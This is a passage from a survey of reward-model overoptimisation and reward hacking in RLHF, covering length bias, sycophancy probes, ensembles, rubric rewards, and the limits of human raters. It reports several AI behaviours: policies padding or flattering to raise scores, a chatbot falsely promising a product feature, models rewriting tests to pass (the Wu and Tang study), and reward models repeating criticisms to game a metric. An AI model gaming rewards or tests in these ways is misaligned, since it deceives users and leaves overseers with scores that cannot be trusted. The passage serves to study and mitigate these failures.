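The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which are also invented values, the peak is at a distance of about 2.7, and the gain is back to zero by about 7.4. The formula does not hold very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope.

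Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to 60,000, so the formula is more convincing than one fitted after all the results were in. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

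The drift penalty made training settle sooner, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so its effect resembled stopping early. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

One of their examples is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest proxy score among ten answers was 0.23, for a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest among a hundred was 0.90, for a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34.

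Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

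### Changing the comparisons

If longer answers win too often in the data, developers can add pairs in which the longer answer loses. If the longer answer wins in 66 of every 100 pairs, 32 extra pairs in which a padded answer loses would make the count even. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a version of this called counterfactual data augmentation, in which the rejected answer is rewritten to include the unwanted feature, so the reward model trains on examples where an answer has the feature and still loses.

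*ODIN* reports that earlier attempts to reduce length bias by balancing the data or adding artificial pairs either made the reward model less accurate or left a sizeable correlation between its scores and length. Balancing can also overcorrect. If people preferred some of the longer answers for their information, making longer and shorter answers win equally often in the data teaches the reward model to ignore something people valued.

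A more general approach is to collect new comparisons during training. Once the policy starts padding its answers, padded answers appear in the new data and people can reject them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction. Collecting new comparisons is expensive, and it works only if people notice the padding and dislike it.

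*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias may also lead a policy to exploit another. It cites a 2026 experiment in which answers that exploited length and answers that exploited flattery occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. A detector trained on one kind of answer also worked on the other, and a policy trained to exploit one bias also exploited the other more. The overlap may make detection easier, but a developer who removes the reward for length should check whether flattery has increased.

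### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* leaves the comparisons alone and changes the reward model, giving it two outputs: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two to people's choices with the usual loss, then adds this term, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of examples:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

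The term is smallest when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score does not correlate with it at all. Another term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. The length score captures what the reward model learns about length, and the developers discard that score before reinforcement learning begins.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to almost zero, while accuracy in predicting people's choices dropped by only about one percentage point, to 69.2%. The imbalance shrank, but the quality score still agreed with people more often when they preferred the longer answer (82.4% of pairs) than when they preferred the shorter one (45.4%). This may be because the correlation is measured across answers to many different prompts, so it can be near zero even if the score still favors the longer of two answers to the same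 prompt.

The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the trained policies. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, they compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. At all but the shortest lengths, policies trained on the quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary training included a direct penalty for length. Eight college students judging pairs of answers also preferred those from the policies trained on the quality score.

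Length suits this method because a program can count tokens exactly. A program can't measure flattery that way, and the study left biases other than length to future work.

### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each one, again varying the seed. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But their scores differed on answers chosen to score well with one of them, especially between reward models built from different language models.

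An ensemble uses this disagreement by combining several reward models' scores, for example by taking their average or median. These scores may not be directly comparable, because the Bradley–Terry fit is unchanged when a constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt. The researchers therefore added a term during training that kept the scores centred near zero.

On summaries of Reddit posts, those selected by a single reward model were judged better than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models built from the same pretrained model, and to 90% with five built from different pretrained models. The larger gain requires pretraining five language models instead of one. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. With a separate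 language model as the judge, ensembles still did better, but more overoptimisation was visible.

Simple algebra shows why ensembles cannot fix everything. Write each member's score as $q + b + e_m$, where $q$ is what people would approve, $b$ is an error that every member makes and $e_m$ is that member's own error. The average of five members is

$$q + b + \tfrac{1}{5}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 + e_5)$$

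If the separate errors are independent and equally large, averaging shrinks their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, but leaves the shared error $b$ unchanged. Lowering the combined score when the members' scores differ doesn't remove $b$ either, because $b$ is the same in every member's score.

This happened in the experiments. With the ensemble as the reward, roughly half of the assistant's answers contained lists, and summaries became twice as long and copied longer stretches from the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. The ensemble's members had seen few answers like these in training, and they all generalized from what they had learned in the same way.

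### Discarding information the labels do not need

InfoRM limits what the reward model can use. Before scoring an answer, the reward model compresses it into a short internal summary $Z$. As Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, training rewards the summary for predicting which answer people preferred and penalises it for keeping other information about the text. In outline, it maximises

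$$I(Z;\,\text{preference}) - \gamma\, I(Z;\,\text{text})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the compression. The technique is called an information bottleneck. Details that do not help to predict preferences should drop out, leaving fewer accidental patterns for the policy to exploit.

The 2025 paper extends an earlier conference version with a way to detect, during training, when answers exploit the reward model. The team observed that the summaries of such answers were far from those of the starting policy's answers. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger when ordinary answers vary little in that direction. They then added a penalty for large distances as an alternative to the usual drift penalty, which limits the policy word by word.

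The same distance can help detect when a model is exploiting the reward during training. The researchers flag an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be that far out, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. If the share of flagged answers rises, that suggests developers should stop or adjust the training. But an unusual answer can also be unusually good, so this method relies on the link the researchers observed between outliers and bad answers, which they found by using GPT-4 to judge which answers were exploiting the reward.

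Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with a standard reward model in comparisons by GPT-4, and that the distance penalty improved the results further. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) provides an outside test more relevant to sycophancy, which measured whether reward models avoided favoring flattering but wrong answers. InfoRM did clearly better than a standard reward model, though generally worse than the paper's own new method.

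The bottleneck is trained to discard information that does not predict people's choices. But length did predict those choices in the OpenAssistant data, and flattery does wherever raters like it, so the training objective favors keeping both.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n selection can go wrong because, among hundreds of answers, a few will be strange enough for the reward model to misjudge them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the score of answers unlike those the language model usually writes. This is a form of pessimism, which means assuming an answer is worse than its score suggests when that score is uncertain.

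To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's internal features $T$ on typical answers. Its predictions are good for answers like those it trained on and poor for unusual ones. The adjusted score subtracts the error:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

The team tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on tasks with known answers. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy reached when choosing from any number of answers, then the accuracy when choosing from 512.

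| Task | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The first column shows the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, measured here by actual correctness instead of a gold model. Pessimism removes most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's scores, so those scores made the choices worse.

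The small network learned from the language model's own answers, whether right or wrong, so it can mark down unusual answers but not ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot already flatters its users regularly, flattery is typical for it and the penalty does not discourage it. The experiments did not cover flattery or polish.

### Penalties based on internal representations

Flattery is hard to count in the text of an answer, but it may leave a trace inside the model reading it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a classifier with a single layer, to find that trace in a reward model's internal activations. The probe gives each answer $t$ a sycophancy score $S(t)$, which they subtract from the reward:

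$$\hat{R}(t) = R(t) - \lambda S(t)$$

They trained the probe on about 400 examples. From the first set, which were opinion questions, it learned to penalise any agreement, so it would have penalised a model for confirming that the earth is round. They therefore added questions about whether film reviews were positive or negative, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong. The remaining examples were open questions and comments on poems. The probe was right on 94% of the examples held back from training.

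To test the penalty, researchers asked a chatbot for comments on 300 poems and had the user say "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. If comments become warmer when the user likes the poem and colder when the user dislikes it, the chatbot is following the user's opinion. Selecting from up to 32 comments with a reward model called UltraRM increased this effect, but selecting with the penalty added reduced it.

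In the same test with another reward model, Starling-RM, selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and reduced it faster with the penalty. So preference-based reward models do not all favour flattery. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's training on artificial comparisons, or its smaller size, might explain the difference.

The main result has several caveats. The probe's training examples included comments on other poems, with neutral comments labelled as honest. The probe therefore learned to penalise warm praise for a poem the user likes, even when the poem is good and the praise is accurate. The test measured how much comments depended on the user's opinion, but not whether they were fair to the poem. It also used only best-of-n selection, so no policy could learn flattery that the probe would miss. The researchers note that probes can be brittle.

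*One Bias After Another* removed the direction in each reward model's activations that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, rather than subtracting a penalty. Switching to the user's wrong answer became significantly less common in 12 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. In the best cases the rate fell by more than half, for example from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model. But another model's rate rose significantly on the school mathematics questions, from 75.6% to 88.7%, so a developer would have to check each reward model separately.

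Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, apply a similar idea during reinforcement learning, but they read the policy's activations instead of the reward model's. They work in representation engineering, the search for directions in a model's activations that correspond to general concepts. They wrote pairs of sentences, one about taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other about doing the task properly, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs. None of the pairs was about programming.

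They then trained small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests, but did not suggest it. At first the models' rewritten tests failed, and the models went back to solving the problems. Their solutions were too rarely correct to get much reward, so they returned to rewriting the tests and learned to do it successfully. Attempts that did this scored much higher on the shortcut direction, so the researchers reduced the reward for attempts with above-average scores.

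The model Phi-4-mini cheated on 24.9% of attempts, down from 99.9%. Its success rate without access to the tests rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model that never had access to them during training. A penalty based on whether another language model classified an attempt as cheating led to a fairly similar cheating rate of 31.6%.

Rewriting a test is much more clearly wrong than writing a persuasive paragraph, so these figures are weak evidence about flattery. Training also changes the policy whose activations the probe reads, and could change how that policy represents shortcuts. The researchers found that the direction was almost the same in models trained with and without access to the tests, but they did not check models trained against the penalty. A probe also can't detect a flaw that the activations don't represent. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a probe did little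 better than guessing on programs that had misled people.

### What a perfect model of approval would still reward

Even if one of these methods made the reward model's score match human approval for every possible answer, the model would still have given a good score to the chatbot that falsely promised an 8K screen, because the customer was happy with the reply when the chat ended.

Or suppose hurried judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one 60% of the time. As in the earlier example of short and long answers, a policy trained on a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly could give the wrong answer about 98% of the time.

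Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiment. It measures the damage when a reward model doesn't match its labels, but not when the labels themselves don't reflect what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their riddle is another example. Of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest. The gold model, which is the experiment's standard for a good answer, gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48.

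Ensembles, bottlenecks and pessimism add no information about which judgements were mistaken. ODIN's discarded length score and the sycophancy probe instead let developers overrule the raters on a particular point. Both this and written criteria that cover more kinds of fault can bring the reward closer to quality on reflection, but only if the developers have identified the faults correctly. For example, when raters chose a longer answer, the comparison did not record whether padding impressed them or they needed the extra explanation.

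## Do written criteria and reasons work better than a single score?

Developers can write down the reasons that a comparison between two answers leaves out. One way is to have a judge score each answer against a rubric, item by item. During training, this judge is usually a language model, because a single run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers. Another way is to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes down what is good or bad about the answers before it gives a verdict.

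### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each prompt. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge marks it as met ($c_j = 1$) or not met ($c_j = 0$). The training reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Some criteria describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give faults negative weights and credit an answer for avoiding them. With $g_j = 1$ when the judge finds the feature that criterion $j$ describes, the reward is

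$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, g_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-g_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

A question from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data shows how much the penalties matter. A patient weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Here are five criteria from the rubric, with their weights:

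- applies the right formula (5);
- recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours (5);
- explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (4);
- shows the calculation (3);
- says that the patient's test result indicates severe acidosis (2).

In an invented example, a concise answer meets every criterion except the last. A padded answer meets all five, but it also cites a clinical trial that does not exist and adds unrelated advice about diet.

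| Rubric | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| The five criteria | 17/19 = 89% | 19/19 = 100% |
| Plus a penalty of 1 for unsupported claims | 18/20 = 90% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Plus penalties of 5 for unsupported claims and 2 for irrelevant material | 24/26 = 92% | 19/26 = 73% |

A penalty of 1, the weight of the only fault in the published rubric, would leave the padded answer ahead. (In training, the team replaced these numbers with weights by category, 0.9 for a fault and 1 for an essential item.) The larger penalties put the concise answer ahead, but only if the judge recognises that the trial is invented. If the judge missed this and noticed only the diet advice, it would give both answers 24/26.

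### Gains from rubrics and checklists

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers. In the baseline, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, it saw the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. In relative terms, this method beat the baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

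A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

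Showing the judge a good answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and combining the two helped most. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than scoring with a reference answer, but the two are 0.3 points apart in the table. GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored higher on HealthBench too. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem.

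In another comparison, removing the criteria about faults left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty writing useful criteria about faults because it must predict which mistakes the model being trained will make.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, addressed that problem by starting from actual answers. They collected answers of varying quality to 130,000 instructions from real users, and a 72-billion-parameter model listed the ways an answer could fail. Each became a weighted yes/no requirement. The same model scored new answers 25 times on each requirement, and the team averaged the scores. For requirements that a program could check, such as including a keyword, they averaged in the program's result. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on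 pairs of answers with clearly different scores.

The first three benchmarks below measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The last two give its win rate against GPT-4.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
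| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The clearest evidence for checklists comes from comparing the same judge with and without one, because the model, the number of scores and most of the prompt stayed the same. The checklist added 8 points on InFoBench and 5 on FollowBench. The paper's title still overstates the case against reward models. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, did far better than the checklist on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. But it made the model worse at following instructions on IFEval and FollowBench, and the checklist was the only method that improved all five results.

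Skywork was also better at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, by 93.0% to 71.4% on safety questions. Viswanathan and colleagues say that checklists are no substitute for safety training.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and an overview could satisfy many of the checklist items. The team added a criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring the response to address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

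### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score because the judge marks criteria wrongly, or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

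At regular intervals during training, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Splitting criteria so that each covers a single fact should reduce the partial matches, which made up 36% of the errors.

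The better judge did not make up for the rubric's omissions. After medical training with that judge, the three strong models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07), but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

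The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more wrong ones. The evidence is correlational, each configuration had only one training run, and all the judges were language models. The judges also rated conciseness separately, which may have made them more sensitive to padding in their overall verdicts. Still, the same models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so it probably did not capture most of what they valued.

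*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that overoptimisation depends mainly on how accurate the reward is among the best answers. In the bicarbonate example, the five-item rubric would distinguish either answer from a hopeless one, but it ranks the two good-looking answers in the wrong order, and a well-trained policy produces answers like those two.

Proposed fixes target different stages of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, which let them identify when a policy began to exploit it. Of these approaches, only repairing the rubric could add a criterion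 that the original rubric lacked.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure closely followed the strong judges' rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training with a weak judge. But because it depends on the same rubric, it probably wouldn't detect a fault that the rubric omits.

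### The cost of strict penalties

If rubrics reward too many claims, the obvious correction is to penalize unsupported ones heavily. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, uses a veto, so a confirmed fault cancels the credit for the positive criteria. This risks making the safest answer one that says very little.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured that effect. They trained models to answer questions at length with several rewards. One gave credit only if every sentence had support in the source document or in reliable general knowledge. Another scored only how much of a rubric's required information the answer covered. A combined reward gave 50% of its weight to support, 40% to coverage and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the starting model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

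| Training reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off. The share of claims that were supported changed much less than these totals, so much of the fall under the rubric-only reward comes from answers making more claims. If 91% of sentences are sound and errors are independent, a 16-sentence answer has no errors about 22% of the time, and a 36-sentence answer only about 3% of the time.

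Rewarding support alone also lowered the smaller model's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%. These results suggest that a graded penalty is better than a veto for general use. However, almost three-quarters of the combined model's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence, so a developer might reasonably prefer the model that says less for questions about drug doses.

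### Who writes the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse one is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote a rubric of criteria from the instruction, without seeing the answers. Judges working without a rubric mostly did no better than chance. Systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy. The researchers report a 27% gap in accuracy between model-written and human rubrics, which extra computation did not close.

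The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria, but they often missed requirements that a person would take for granted. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine, where model-written rubrics captured the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria.

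These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, but the model-written rubrics in that experiment did slightly better than human ones only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Without one, they did worse. Access to expert knowledge may therefore matter more than whether a person writes the rubric. Rubrics written by people can also be unbalanced. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also went to criteria that reward the presence of something.

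*Rubricon* (2026) tests criteria on sample answers and favours criteria that a stronger model's answers meet more often than a weaker model's. It also removes criteria that evasive answers can satisfy. This should catch many empty criteria, but the comparison assumes that the stronger model's answers are better on whatever the criterion measures. If the stronger model pads its answers more, a useful criterion against padding would look like a bad one.

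### Reward models that write their reasons

A generative reward model usually reads two answers, writes criticisms of both and names the better one. Developers commonly train it by rewarding correct verdicts, but with only two options, a model can often be right by luck. If it finds the real reason in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses that receive full reward.

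In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' criticisms with human ones and found that models can reach the correct verdict with flawed criticisms. This happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one example, a model correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution, but said that both answers were factually correct and praised the winner's structure. The human judge had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. A reward model that learns to rely on structure will choose wrongly when the inaccurate answer is better structured.

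The Alibaba team therefore rewarded agreement with the human's reasons as well as the verdict:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if a separate language model judges the model's main criticisms similar enough to the human's, and 0 otherwise. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini identified sound criticisms 86% of the time when it compared them with human ones, but only 49% of the time when it judged them directly. Human criticisms are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for examples without them, and kept updating it as the reward model changed.

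Adding the bonus improved the 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average score of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores in the table average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The bonus had a clearer effect on policies trained with the reward model. On average, four judge models preferred the policy trained with the bonus version in 52.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the verdict-only version in 39.4%, with the rest ties. The preferred policy's answers were also shorter.

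The similarity score could also be gamed. At first, the team measured recall, the share of the human's criticisms that the model also made. The reward model learned to write many criticisms because one was likely to match, and its benchmark results got worse. The team then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match the human's. If the human names two faults, a list of 20 criticisms that includes both has 100% recall but 10% precision, which gives an F1 of 18%.

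In longer runs, the model exploited the F1 reward by repeating the same criticism. Its outputs became very long and the reward for its reasons rose, while its verdicts got worse. This may be because the comparison model counted each repetition as another match. If the human named two faults, one correct criticism and three wrong ones give a precision of 25% and an F1 of 33%. Counting the correct one ten times would raise the precision to 77% and the F1 to 61%, above the 50% needed for the bonus. The team then instructed the comparison model to check for repetition first, which addresses this exploit but not any still unnoticed.

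Other researchers have scored reasons differently. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a score for the model's reasons by the score for its verdict, and gives more credit when the reasons that match the human's come first. *Judging the Justification* (2026) checks whether the model's reasons are valid and support its verdict, without using human explanations. Matching reasons to a human's gives a reward model no credit for noticing a fault the human missed. Checking the reasons directly avoids this, but relies on a model to recognise a sound argument, which GPT-5-mini did poorly in the Alibaba test.

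### Where written criteria help most

Written criteria work best when someone can list the requirements in advance and the judge can check them. In the checklist experiment, the largest gain on FollowBench was for instructions that restrict an answer's content. Checklist training raised the score on these from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics help small judges more than large ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps leading to a correct answer, even in mathematics, where a program can check the result.

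Written criteria are less useful for qualities that are hard to itemise. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) re-examined scores for Korean essays on 16 criteria. The models' essays had higher total scores because they did better on formal features and organisation, but the students' essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing. Readers also disagreed most about creativity and natural phrasing, so giving these qualities more weight would make the reward noisier.

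The information a judge can see often limits how well the judge can check factual claims. A criterion requiring every statement about a product to match the product data would have exposed the chatbot's false promise of an 8K screen, but the customer had only the chatbot's reply and could not have applied it.

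## How far can human judgements be trusted to correct a model?

The customer in the simulated shop judged wrongly because of missing information, not carelessness. Other mistaken verdicts have different causes. The evaluators in the reading study by Wen and colleagues lacked time, and a tester who can't follow tangled code lacks skill. A rater who picks the more confident of two answers without checking either is systematically biased towards the wrong feature.

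Each cause of mistaken judgements needs a different remedy. More time helps a hurried rater but not a customer who can't see the product data. Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose nine raters judge an answer independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which has probability

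$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{\,9-k}\approx 0.90$$

If an answer is wrong but polished, the polish might lower each rater's chance of being right to 40%. Replacing 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.6 in the same formula then gives about 0.27.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
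| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote among more raters reduces random error but amplifies a bias that most of them share. Overall accuracy can hide this second effect. For example, if one answer in five is polished but wrong, going from one rater to nine raises overall accuracy from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on the polished wrong answers drops from 40% to 27%. Because the vote accepts these answers more often than a single rater did, training on it rewards the policy more often for producing them.

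Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem either. Two independent raters who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard, that rate would fit raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are right 16% of the time equally well. Nobody believes the second figure, but rejecting it requires evidence other than the agreement rate.

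### Tone and first impressions

Raters agree less about faults that take effort to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark specific errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether the model had refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether the text contained factual errors.

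The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less, so a single score can hide them.

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They also labelled 300 outputs themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

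Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is better evidence that it did, although the researchers knew what they were testing and say their labels are not strictly unbiased. Complex language also went with higher scores (a correlation of 0.53), but that preference may be partly justified, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers.

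First impressions affected the error labels too. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradict themselves, yet the crowdworkers marked them down for both. Asking raters about each fault separately, as a rubric does, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently.

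### Length and the number of claims

A bias towards length is hard to isolate because some longer answers are better. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to a wordy, chatty style.

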